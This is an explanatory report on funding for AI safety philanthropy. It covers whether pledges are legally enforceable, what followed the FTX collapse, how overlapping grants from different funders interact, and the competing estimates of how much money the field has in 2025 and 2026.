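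Under US contract law, a pledge is normally enforceable only if the donor received something in return, which lawyers call consideration. It does not have to be worth as much as the gift. In *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank* (1927), New York's highest court enforced the unpaid part of a $5,000 pledge after the donor's death. The college had accepted $1,000 during her lifetime for a scholarship fund in her name, and the court found that the college had taken on a duty in exchange.

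A charity may also have a claim if it reasonably relied on the promise and would suffer an injustice without the money. Suppose a donor signs a letter promising a laboratory $3 million, and the laboratory then rents a building it could not otherwise afford. That laboratory would have a much better case than one that hired staff after reading about a donor's general plans in a newspaper.

Expecting the money is not enough to make a pledge enforceable. In *Congregation Kadimah Toras-Moshe v. DeLeo* (1989), the highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce a dying man's oral promise of $25,000 to a synagogue. The synagogue had budgeted the money for a library, but the court found that this did not amount to reliance.

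US states differ on when a charitable pledge is legally binding. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, would enforce a pledge without proof that the charity relied on it. Iowa's highest court took that approach in 1974, but many other courts still look for reliance or consideration (something given in exchange for the pledge). A written agreement helps in either case because it can show who promised what, when each payment is due and which conditions apply.

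English law is stricter about gifts. In *Re Hudson* (1885), a donor signed a form promising £20,000 in five yearly instalments to a fund for paying off chapel debts. He died after paying £12,000. The court held that his estate did not owe the remaining £8,000, because the fund had given him nothing in return for the promise.

The donor's signature was therefore not enough. In England, a donor who wants to be bound can sign a deed, which must say that it is a deed and also be signed by a witness. A promise in a deed is binding even if the donor gets nothing in return. If there is no deed or consideration, a charity that relied on a promise of money will usually struggle to enforce it, because English courts generally allow reliance as a defence but not as the basis of a new claim.

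Anthropic's founders would have a strong defence in either country, because their pledge names no charity, sets no payment date and expressly allows them to withdraw. A safety laboratory that hired ten researchers because of the pledge could hardly argue that the founders had promised to pay the researchers' salaries. Musk's private offer to cover OpenAI's shortfall, by contrast, concerned a particular organisation.

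The employees' pledges may be more binding, because Anthropic offers its match in return for them. But that agreement is between the employee and the company, so a charity hoping for the money might have no right to enforce it. Even after the shares enter a donor-advised fund, the charity has no claim to them until the fund promises it a grant.

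## How do announcements affect organisations, careers and other donors?

People make plans around grants that a funder has awarded but not yet paid, and some suffered badly when FTX collapsed. There is much less evidence about the effects of headline pledges that name no recipient, such as the one from Anthropic's founders.

Large announcements could do harm in three ways. Organisations may hire staff and start projects, counting on money that has not arrived. People may choose careers in the belief that funding is plentiful. Other donors may hold back because the field already looks well funded. Most of the evidence comes from 2021 to 2023, when money for effective altruist causes, including AI safety, seemed to grow very quickly and then suddenly shrank.

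### The $46 billion estimate

In July 2021 the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruist causes. Its *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) breaks the figure down by donor.

| Donors | Estimated commitment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | $22.5 billion | 90% of Dustin Moskovitz's estimated wealth |
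| FTX's founders | $16.5 billion | Mostly Sam Bankman-Fried's estimated wealth |
| GiveWell's other donors | $3.3 billion | Present value of future gifts |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | $2 billion | Rough guess |
| Members of two giving pledges, and medium-sized donors | $1.8 billion | Discounted pledges and a guess |

"Committed" mostly meant that wealthy people intended to give the money away at some point. Two fortunes made up 85% of the total. Actual giving was about $420 million a year, roughly 1% of that total, and FTX's founders had so far given only millions a year.

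The article acknowledged these weaknesses, warning that the total could easily be wrong by $10 billion, that FTX could lose 80% of its value in a crash, and that its founders could not sell much of their stake without driving down the price. 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, a talk given later that year, said the figures could easily vary by a factor of five in either direction, which would put the total between $9 billion and $230 billion.

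### Were people scarcer than money?

80,000 Hours concluded that money had grown faster than the number of people able to use it well, and called the difference a "funding overhang". Its example used what it called "semi-made-up numbers". If 30% of 7,500 people took donor-funded jobs costing $100,000 each, donors would need $225 million a year. A $50 billion fund could pay out 2%, or $1 billion, a year indefinitely, which would leave $775 million a year unused.

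The same formula would have produced a surplus even without FTX. Removing FTX's $16.5 billion leaves $29.6 billion, which would provide about $592 million a year, still more than twice the salary bill. Yet funders had to turn down many more projects after FTX collapsed. The formula covers only the salaries of people already in the movement, so it leaves out computing, academics outside the movement and any growth in the number of projects. It also assumes that donors would release money about twice as fast as they were.

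80,000 Hours based its career advice on the supposed surplus, saying that the movement most needed people who could think up large projects, run them or evaluate grants. The article's author would usually have chosen one extra person well suited to such work over a donor giving $3 million a year, and often over one giving $10 million. For junior and supporting staff, the equivalent donation was $400,000 to $4 million a year.

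But someone who remembered only the $46 billion could have missed how scarce jobs were. 80,000 Hours estimated that its job board would list about 240 supporting roles a year, while perhaps 1,000 people early in their careers wanted such work, or about four candidates for every job. It told readers to have a backup plan.

Nobody has shown how many people changed careers because of the estimate. The organisation's newsletter had about 150,000 subscribers, so the advice could have influenced many people. However, the organisation's best figure for the movement's growth, about 14% a year, covers the year before the article appeared, so it doesn't measure the article's effect. People also had other reasons to move into AI safety, including worry about AI. In May 2023, 80,000 Hours published changes to its advice in response to the FTX collapse.

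### What happened to people and projects after FTX failed

The best-documented case is Korbinian Kettnaker, a doctoral student at Cambridge. Howcroft (2023) reported in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that Kettnaker had won $158,000 from the FTX Future Fund and began a four-year doctorate in the philosophy of computer science in October 2022. The money had not arrived by November, but he expected it before his first end-of-term bill.

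After FTX failed, his college gave him until 31 January to find another source of funding. He found none and left the next day. His fees and living costs came to £45,000 a year. The full award would have covered a little under three years of them at the exchange rate Howcroft used.

The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* retells the story from the same Reuters report, so the two articles are evidence of only one abandoned doctorate. Howcroft also found at least 20 researchers at leading universities whose Future Fund grants exceeded $100,000 each. One recipient believed that hundreds of students had received $10,000 to $50,000. Neither figure shows how many recipients lost money or had to stop.

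Some grantees found other funding. One researcher whose FTX grant fell through later got a salary from two other funders, partly for work already done. Reporters are probably more likely to cover people whose plans collapsed than people who found other money, so news stories may exaggerate how often grantees had to give up.

Both Kettnaker and this researcher were counting on awards made to them personally, which is much more reasonable than counting on the Future Fund's remark that it could in principle manage $1 billion. Their cases support the claim that people plan around awards they have not yet received, but do not show that anyone hired staff because of the $1 billion figure alone.

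Open Philanthropy soon invited applications from the fund's grantees who had not received some or all of their awards, and from those who had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors. Employers could also apply if they did not want to pay staff with money that a court might reclaim.

Open Philanthropy said it would judge applications to the call by the standard it used for its other grants, while giving some weight to the value of stability, and warned that a "sizeable fraction" might fail. It has not said how many of the rejected projects closed, so there is no reliable count of cancelled projects.

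The $753,162 that Open Philanthropy lists for career transitions is the part of this support that went to individuals who needed help moving to other work. Many organisations' grants appear elsewhere in the database. Five awards the size of Kettnaker's would have exceeded this total, so it was never meant to replace what FTX had promised.

### Higher standards for everyone

The collapse also affected organisations that had never received money from FTX. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments for AI risk, biosecurity and building the effective altruism community, which it called "longtermist" because of their importance for the long-run future. It still paid its existing commitments and made some urgent grants. It expected many more applications and said it would have to fund a smaller proportion of them.

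By early 2023 Open Philanthropy had lifted its pause and set a new minimum standard for grants. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* explains how it set that standard. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, and sorted them into tiers. They then estimated how much the organisation could spend each year if its money had to last 20 to 50 years, and chose the tiers it could afford.

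| Past longtermist grants, by value | Treatment under the new standard |
|---|---|
| About 40% | Would qualify |
| About 30% | Would qualify under some conditions, such as being quick to investigate |
| About 30% | Would not qualify |

Open Philanthropy's best guess was that 55% of the money would have met the new standard. It stressed that the other 45% had not gone to bad projects. It also expected its total longtermist giving to stay level or rise, because so many good projects now lacked other support. The new standard therefore mainly affected which organisations got money. A group could lose its next grant without any funder breaking a promise to it.

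FTX was only one reason for the change. The fall in Meta's share price had reduced the money available to Open Philanthropy, and the number of people seeking grants had been rising. Either could have raised the standard even if FTX had not collapsed, so the difference between 100% and 55% does not measure the effect of FTX.

Open Philanthropy said it would end support for more projects than usual, but would try to give them time to plan. One commenter, who had worked on starting new charities, wrote that uncertainty about later funding deterred potential founders. That is one person's experience, but it suggests that a sudden change may also prevent some projects from starting, and a count of cancelled grants would miss them.

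### Has the money expected in 2026 changed plans and careers?

By autumn 2026 the sums under discussion were far larger than in 2021. According to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), Alexander Berger expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe reached a similar estimate by assuming that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees give away 10% a year of the roughly $370 billion they hold. Like the $46 billion, this estimate is mostly a forecast about shares that their owners may not sell, and it covers every cause, not only AI safety.

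Nonprofits have begun to prepare for possible new donations. Before Anthropic's listing, Woo reported in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that charities were already talking to employees of AI companies who might become donors. After the listing, Pollard found that nonprofits were getting ready to expand but not counting on an immediate windfall. Neither article contains figures for hiring or budgets.

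Some people in AI safety are also planning for a crash. For a strategy summit in October, Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose, for example, 80% of their value within two years. One respondent reported that an AI model had put the chance at 10%, but said their own guess would have been higher. Another thought that funding might matter much less if AI had stalled. Even then, an organisation with two years of rent to pay would still need the money.

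The effect on hiring is easiest to see among funders. Sharp reported in December, in *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions*, that funders and AI companies' social impact teams were trying to recruit skilled staff from nonprofits and would pay them far more than the nonprofits could. Expected funding may therefore draw staff away from the organisations it is supposed to support before those organisations receive any.

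Career advice in 2026 resembles the advice of 2021. In May, a Coefficient staff member argued that grantmakers were scarce, much the same case 80,000 Hours had made. The case is stronger now because Coefficient had already sharply increased its AI safety grants and did not need to wait for Anthropic's founders to give.

People who want to enter the field also have many training programmes to choose from. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes that accept outsiders and are free or cover participants' costs. Its November additions include a paid research placement at Anthropic, a fellowship for senior security professionals and a course for technical people moving into policy. Two of the three grew out of an existing residency. The list shows that new places are opening, but not that future donations are the reason, since companies' hiring needs and grants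 already made could also explain the growth.

### When one funder's promise reduces another's grant

Suppose Funder A plans to give a laboratory $500,000. Funder B thinks the laboratory should have $700,000 and promises the other $200,000. Funder A can keep its grant at $500,000 or reduce it.

| Funder A's response | Funder A gives | Laboratory's total if B pays | Laboratory's total if B never pays |
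|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $500,000 | $700,000 | $500,000 |
| Cuts its grant by half of B's promise | $400,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Cuts its grant by all of B's promise | $300,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |

If Funder A deducts the full $200,000, the laboratory gains nothing from B's promise. Funder A has $200,000 more to spend on other projects, so B's money would in effect fund whatever A chooses next. If B then fails to pay, the laboratory ends up with less than if B had promised nothing. Funder A could avoid that risk by waiting until B's money arrived, or by agreeing to reverse the cut if it didn't.

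An anonymous grantee described a case like this from the winter of 2022–23. While the grantee's organisation was discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy, it received $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy then agreed to cover the lower of the organisation's two budgets, minus the $200,000.

Someone retelling the story second-hand had first accused Open Philanthropy of cutting a grant it had already promised, but withdrew the accusation after learning the order of events. The grantee understood why Open Philanthropy didn't want to pay the full amount, but thought it unfair that one funder had saved $200,000 without consulting the other. The grantee also regretted not explaining that some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money could have paid for other work.

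An Open Philanthropy employee could not identify the project, but agreed that once a funder has agreed to a grant, it generally shouldn't reduce that grant by the full amount another funder gives. The researcher who had lost an FTX grant had a grant reduced in a similar way and thought it entirely reasonable, because the two grants paid for the same fixed period of work.

That researcher suggested two reasons why a funder might make such cuts. It might promise the whole sum so that a project could start at once, while hoping that others would pay a fair share later. Or it might think a project worth supporting at $100,000 but likely to grow too fast at $200,000. The researcher also thought such cuts would give grantees a reason to hide other offers, and smaller funders a reason to avoid any project that Open Philanthropy might support.

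An adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund preferred that two funders each pay half of what they think an organisation should receive. If one thinks it should receive $500,000 and the other $700,000, they pay $250,000 and $350,000, for a total of $600,000. Both funders then influence the total, and neither can leave the other to pay all of it.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged this kind of substitution when it helped FTX's grantees. Stern, who worked there, said large donors could either contribute to Open Philanthropy's own effort, "effectively funging us" (replacing money it would otherwise have spent), or ask to see applications and choose projects themselves.

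These examples concern particular grants, so they don't show that a $25 billion announcement discourages a donor with $5,000. The closest evidence for that is the 2021 career advice from 80,000 Hours, which said that the growth in funding had made "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate, less valuable compared with other careers. It encouraged many people already doing this to consider switching. The advice was based partly on an FTX fortune that had barely begun to reach charities. 80,000 Hours also said that medium-sized donors could still support small projects that the largest funders missed.

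Nobody has counted how many donors took the advice. Giving across the wider movement has since recovered, rising by about 40% in one recent year to nearly $2 billion. In the same year, new pledges to Giving What We Can rose by 24%, and more than a thousand people joined. Its members typically promise a tenth of their income. Small donors have not stopped giving, although they might have given more if the large fortunes had received less attention.

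### What an early announcement can achieve

Funders often have to announce money before they can spend it well, because applicants won't write proposals for a fund they have never heard of. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI safe. The foundation expected most grants to be between $100,000 and $2 million. The first application took under an hour to complete, and the foundation aimed to decide within eight weeks.

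An applicant could weigh those facts before giving up other work. The stated total was enough for more than one or two projects, and the timetable limited how long applicants would wait. A pledge with no date, recipients or application process is much less useful to a researcher.

Announcements can also lead people to start new projects. At its launch, the FTX Future Fund published project ideas it wanted to support and invited people to pursue them, and within months it had made hundreds of grants and investments. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals likewise helped raise its technical safety grants far above the previous year's total. Both funders had money to award soon after the announcement. Some applicants would surely have sought funding anyway, so the totals overstate the announcements' effect.

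A promise can also attract other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges, for example, make each outside dollar worth more to the grantee. A large funder's decision may reassure a smaller donor who has no time to investigate a laboratory. But the same award can lead another donor to assume that the laboratory no longer needs help, so the overall effect may vary by project.

### What a causal study would need

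The accounts of Kettnaker, of the researcher who found other money, and of the grantee whose award shrank are anecdotes. Open Philanthropy's tiers are better evidence of how one large funder reacted, but they cannot separate the effect of FTX's collapse from that of the fall in share prices. A causal study would need a comparison group and the dates when each group heard about the money, won an award and received payment.

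By the time of the collapse in November 2022, some Future Fund grantees had received their full awards, while others with similar awards had received nothing. If paperwork caused most of that difference, researchers could compare the two groups' staff numbers and research over the next three years. They would have to allow for paid grantees who were afraid to spend the money in case the bankruptcy estate demanded it back.

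The effect on careers would be easier to study with an experiment. A career advice organisation could randomly show some newsletter readers the amount donors had pledged and others the amount they had paid in the past year, then compare how many in each group applied for jobs or training. It would need to follow both groups for several years, because a person may apply for a course on impulse but take much longer to leave a profession.

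To measure the effect on other donors, funders could record how much they planned to give each project before learning what anyone else had promised. A large funder could then announce a randomly chosen set of its awards immediately and the rest three months later. If other donors gave less to the projects announced early, the announcements probably discouraged them. The funder would have to tell every grantee about its award immediately, so that nobody turned down a job or dismissed staff because they didn't know about the funding.

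## Do announcements make safety research look better funded than it is?

Announcements make AI safety look better funded than it is when people count pledged shares, or a decade of grants, as money the field can spend now. Estimates range from $111 million for a single year to well over $100 billion, depending on the method. But published grant lists can also make the field look worse funded than it is, because funders leave out some of their largest awards.

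### Adding up the funders

The most detailed current estimate is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November. It covers 13 funders and explains where each figure came from, though Manifund describes many as best guesses.

Some of the funders are new. Lightcone Commons is a platform where several donors fund grants together, with advice from part-time evaluators. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August.

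| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Planned grants |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Guess from two announcements |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target in old hiring materials |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m | Stated maximum, including other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | Sum it planned to "mobilize" |
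| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Recommendations in its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Expected first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Guess |
| Four smaller funders | $7m | $33m | Mostly extrapolations |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m | |

Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all supported the field for a long time. The growth in 2026 therefore comes mostly from established donors giving more, and the public's new interest in AI has so far brought in few new large donors.

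Some money appears in the table twice. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025, so subtracting that leaves $564 million. For 2026 the possible overlaps are larger:

- Dustin Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and planned to give about $5 million to the first Lightcone round. Coefficient may count both sums in its $1 billion.
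- BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that expects to give about $11 million, gets much of its own funding from Coefficient.
- The Tactical Opportunities Fund had sent $2.8 million through Manifund by November, and the old Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons.

Removing all of these would cut the 2026 total by about $50 million, or 3%. Grantees' announcements could add more duplicates. For instance, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes money that Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and others also report as their own giving.

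### The guesses behind the largest entries

Manifund calculated Coefficient's $409 million for 2025 by adding the listed grants from two Coefficient funds, $324 million from one for AI and $85 million from one for global catastrophic risks more broadly. That total could be too high, because some of the second fund's grants may have little to do with AI, or too low, because neither list includes unpublished grants. Coefficient's own figure for technical safety, security and field-building that year was $351 million.

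The $1 billion for 2026 comes from *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which forecast about that much in AI grants from Good Ventures alone. Coefficient Giving's later forecast supports the guess, but these are commitments, and many will take years to pay. If Coefficient paid half of each commitment in the year it was made and the other half the following year, its published yearly totals imply that it would have paid about $260 million in 2025 and would pay about $675 million in 2026. Payments lag because commitments are growing so fast, and they would catch up if commitments stopped growing.

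Longview's figure has changed the most. In the summer, Manifund estimated it at roughly $350 million by doubling the $177 million rise in Longview's website total over the first half of the year. This assumed the second half would match the first, although one or two large gifts could have produced most of the rise.

By November Manifund had replaced the estimate with $200 million, a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. The new figure isn't obviously better, because if the website total was right, Longview needed to direct only $23 million more after June to reach it. The revision cut the field's expected funding by $150 million, three times all the possible double counting.

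Manifund's $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation is based on the $130 million or more in AI resilience grants that Zaremba mentioned in June and the Foundation's $1 billion plan for all programmes. Manifund in effect assigned a quarter of the $1 billion to AI resilience. Model safety is only one of that programme's four areas, so its share must be less than $250 million.

Manifund cites a September article in Inside Philanthropy, which reported that the Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all programmes but had paid nearly $200 million. The article also said that the $1 billion goal counts approved agreements rather than payments. If AI resilience grants were paid at the same rate as grants overall, about $65 million of the $250 million would have reached grantees.

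Astralis said in a job advertisement that it planned to mobilise about $100 million in 2026 and to make $100 million in grants in 2027. The 2026 sum is therefore probably money raised from donors, much of which Astralis will grant later.

The next table shows how much these choices matter.

| Adjustment for 2026 | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's entries, added together | | $1,852m |
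| Remove all possible double counting | −$50m | $1,802m |
| Remove the sum Astralis planned to mobilise | −$100m | $1,702m |
| Count only the $130m the OpenAI Foundation described in June | −$120m | $1,582m |
| Count Coefficient's estimated payments instead of its commitments | −$325m | $1,257m |

The last figure is more than twice the 2025 total, so AI safety funding is growing quickly even on a cautious count. The figure still isn't a total for money paid, because the other entries are mostly awards, targets and recommendations.

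Manifund also left out some announcements that would have raised the total. The Navigation Fund, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund says that the money does not seem to have materialised and that the announcement is no longer on the foundation's website. A total compiled from press releases would have included the $20 million every year.

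### Why earlier totals were so much lower

Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2025, puts the field's funding at $111.2 million for 2024 and cites older estimates of $9 million for 2017 and $40 million for 2019. Compared with the 2024 figure, Manifund's $566 million for 2025 looks like a fivefold increase in one year.

Much of that increase comes from different definitions. McAleese counted research on the risks of advanced AI and tried to exclude grants for other causes. For example, he included only $13.2 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $19.9 million, while Manifund used that fund's full total for 2025. He put Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving at $63.6 million, but Open Philanthropy later reported $168 million for technical safety, security and field-building for the same year. By its own count, its giving roughly doubled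 in 2025, which is a better guide to the field's growth than the fivefold jump.

McAleese's total was also broader in that it included $10 million from the US National Science Foundation. It counted $9.9 million for OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, but only $4.9 million of that appears in the nonprofit's tax records.

A reader of the overview compiled another table, which put 2024 funding at $189 million. The reader assigned $30 million to the Future of Life Institute, assuming that it could get $300 million from its donated cryptocurrency and spend it over ten years. McAleese estimated $5 million, based on the grant programmes the institute announced that year. The reader's guess about the pace of spending therefore added $25 million, almost a third of the difference between the two totals. The reader also counted $30 million for AI companies' own safety work and $20 million from the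 British government, neither of which is philanthropy.

### Safety funding beside spending on AI

The fairest comparison in McAleese's overview is for 2023. Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $80 million to AI safety that year, including some money that passed from one to another. Google DeepMind alone had yearly expenses of about $1 billion, over twelve times as much. Using Microsoft's agreement to invest $10 billion in OpenAI instead would exaggerate the gap, because that was an investor's commitment rather than one year's spending.

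The companies also do their own safety research. McAleese estimated what it would cost to run the safety teams of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, as nonprofits. He multiplied the number of safety staff by their average pay, then doubled the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. His estimate was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

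Doubling wages probably gives too low an estimate for companies that run large experiments. At Redwood Research, total spending was 3.3 times wages, and using that multiplier would raise the estimate to about $53 million. With either multiplier, the companies' teams added substantially to the $80 million from the three funders, but the total was still small compared with what DeepMind alone spent.

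The 2023 ratio is a poor guide to 2026 because both sides have grown enormously since. OpenAI has not published how much of its computing power it uses for safety, and computing may now cost more than the researchers.

### How critics count the money

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who researches technology and culture, published the best-known critical count. In *2023*, a Techdirt review of that year's alarm about AI, she wrote that effective altruism had given half a billion dollars to an "AI Existential Risk" ecosystem since 2014. Her sources included funders' websites and public grant databases, so the figure mostly measured awards.

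She later raised it to over $1 billion. In a post copied on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, she pointed out that two summaries, which gave totals of $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Adding it brought the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

The addition combines money at two stages. The $665 million was the market value of Buterin's Shiba Inu tokens, which sold for about $500 million, and most of that had not become grants. Manifund lists $7.08 million in grants from the institute for 2025, although it also spends money on its own campaigns. Without the tokens, the totals in both summaries fall below $1 billion.

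In November 2025 David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, used the count to argue that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that Sacks described the money as paying for a global publicity campaign. But the count includes research as well as advocacy, and it covers more than a decade, so it averages less than $100 million a year.

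Sacks's evidence for the campaign's effect was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the two countries differ in many ways besides charitable funding. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which aren't the risks these donors emphasise. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and benefits.

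A year later, a billion dollars no longer seems a large estimate, since Manifund's figures suggest that funders will award well over that in 2026 alone. Sacks would now have better grounds for calling the field rich, but not for claiming that its money explains public opinion.

Other critics count money that donors have only pledged. In August 2026, before either Anthropic or OpenAI had listed its shares, Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) described "well over $100 billion in philanthropic dry powder". That is more than 50 times what Manifund expects the funders to give in 2026. The article did state that the money would become available only after the companies listed, but "dry powder" usually means cash that investors have ready. The pledges also cover every cause, not only AI safety. Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy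 boom* (2026) reported that even Coefficient, a likely channel for this wealth, was on track to give $2 billion to all its causes that year.

Some criticism doesn't depend on the field's total funding. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* examined the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of reporters it places at outlets such as Bloomberg and the Guardian. Its funders include Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. The salaries have already been paid, and a few million dollars could pay for many reporters. It is reasonable to ask whether philanthropy should fund reporters' salaries, even if the field as a whole is poorly funded.

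### How advocates count it

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) called efforts to reduce AI's risks "profoundly underfunded". It estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety and security funding in 2024.

By that ratio, AI safety and security received $450–750 million in 2024, four to seven times McAleese's total of $111 million. Using his total, climate would have received 81 to 135 times as much as AI safety. Coefficient could thus have made the field look far poorer by defining it more narrowly. Its comparison also soon became outdated. If climate giving has stayed at the 2023 level, it is about five to eight times Manifund's expected total for 2026.

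Comparing AI safety with climate philanthropy does not show how much money either cause needs. Coefficient argued, more practically, that outside donors could often find grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures would fund. Some policy groups, for example, need donors who share their politics or come from their region, so a field can have plenty of money from one source and still lack money from others.

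By spring 2026, Coefficient Giving was saying in a recruiting notice, "Our biggest bottleneck is people, not funding." *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* said that dozens of philanthropists hoped to deploy tens of billions of dollars in the next several years. These claims are compatible with the earlier call for more funders, which concerned how little money had reached the field compared with the risk. The recruiting notices concerned money that donors had available but lacked the staff to grant.

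Money in a donor's account does little for applicants until it is granted. *We're building grantmaking.ai* predicted that billions would flow into AI safety but that small projects would struggle to get any of it. Grantmaking.ai's first round gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, according to Manifund, although reviewers had endorsed 91. If the 33 winners were all among those 91, funding the other 58 at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million, roughly a thousandth of what Manifund expects funders to give in 2026.

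### What do people believe about the field's funding?

No published survey appears to have asked the public, policymakers or AI researchers how much money they think safety research receives. The poll that Sacks cited was about AI's benefits and harms. Any claim about how announcements affect public belief is therefore an inference from press coverage, which shows what figures readers may have seen but not what they concluded.

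The inference is still reasonable, because headlines include the largest figures and usually omit the qualifications. A legislator who has read about a billion-dollar network might think that university safety laboratories don't need public money. Another might give AI safety groups more attention after concluding that they are powerful lobbyists. A survey could test both possibilities by asking people to estimate last year's grants and then say whether the field needs more money.

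### When the records make the field look poorer

Someone who ignored announcements and relied on public grant lists would underestimate funding for safety research. In November, Coefficient's AI fund listed 75 grants for 2026, worth $240.6 million. Manifund found that the list omitted awards of $160 million to Resolution, more than $70 million to Redwood Research and $10 million for a new mathematicians' institute. Together, these were worth as much as everything on the list. A reader comparing the list with the $324 million shown for 2025 might have thought Coefficient was giving less, when it had committed $352 million in August alone.

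Other funders publish even less. Longview Philanthropy sends reports on its private funds directly to donors. However, its *Frontier AI Fund* states that the fund raised $20 million and disbursed $11.1 million in its first nine months, to September 2025, which is one of the field's few figures for money paid. The old Long-Term Future Fund's public database is missing about 123 grants worth $4.9 million, or 14% of everything the fund gave. Astralis has no 2025 entry in Manifund's table, although it raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months.

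Late publication affects the most recent years most. The Future of Life Institute did not publish its 2025 grants until July 2026. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* thought its 2025 figures depended too heavily on when organisations published their reports to show a trend. The table also leaves out government funding and most corporate support. For example, it omits computing power that the chipmaker NVIDIA has promised to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, which NVIDIA values at $250 million over five years.

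Manifund is trying to fill these gaps with Trace, a database that combines funders' lists, tax returns and recipients' disclosures. *Announcing Trace* put the database's total at $2.8 billion in August 2026, and by November it had reached $3.5 billion. The total covers many years, and Manifund may have added older grants as well as new ones, so the $700 million increase isn't necessarily money the field received in those three months.

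Trace also contains guesses. Manifund uses AI to assign most grants to a cause and estimates the giving of funders that don't report it. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, it can itemise only 9% of an estimated $47 million. Manifund marks such estimates, but a critic or an advocate who quotes the $3.5 billion probably won't mention that it includes them.
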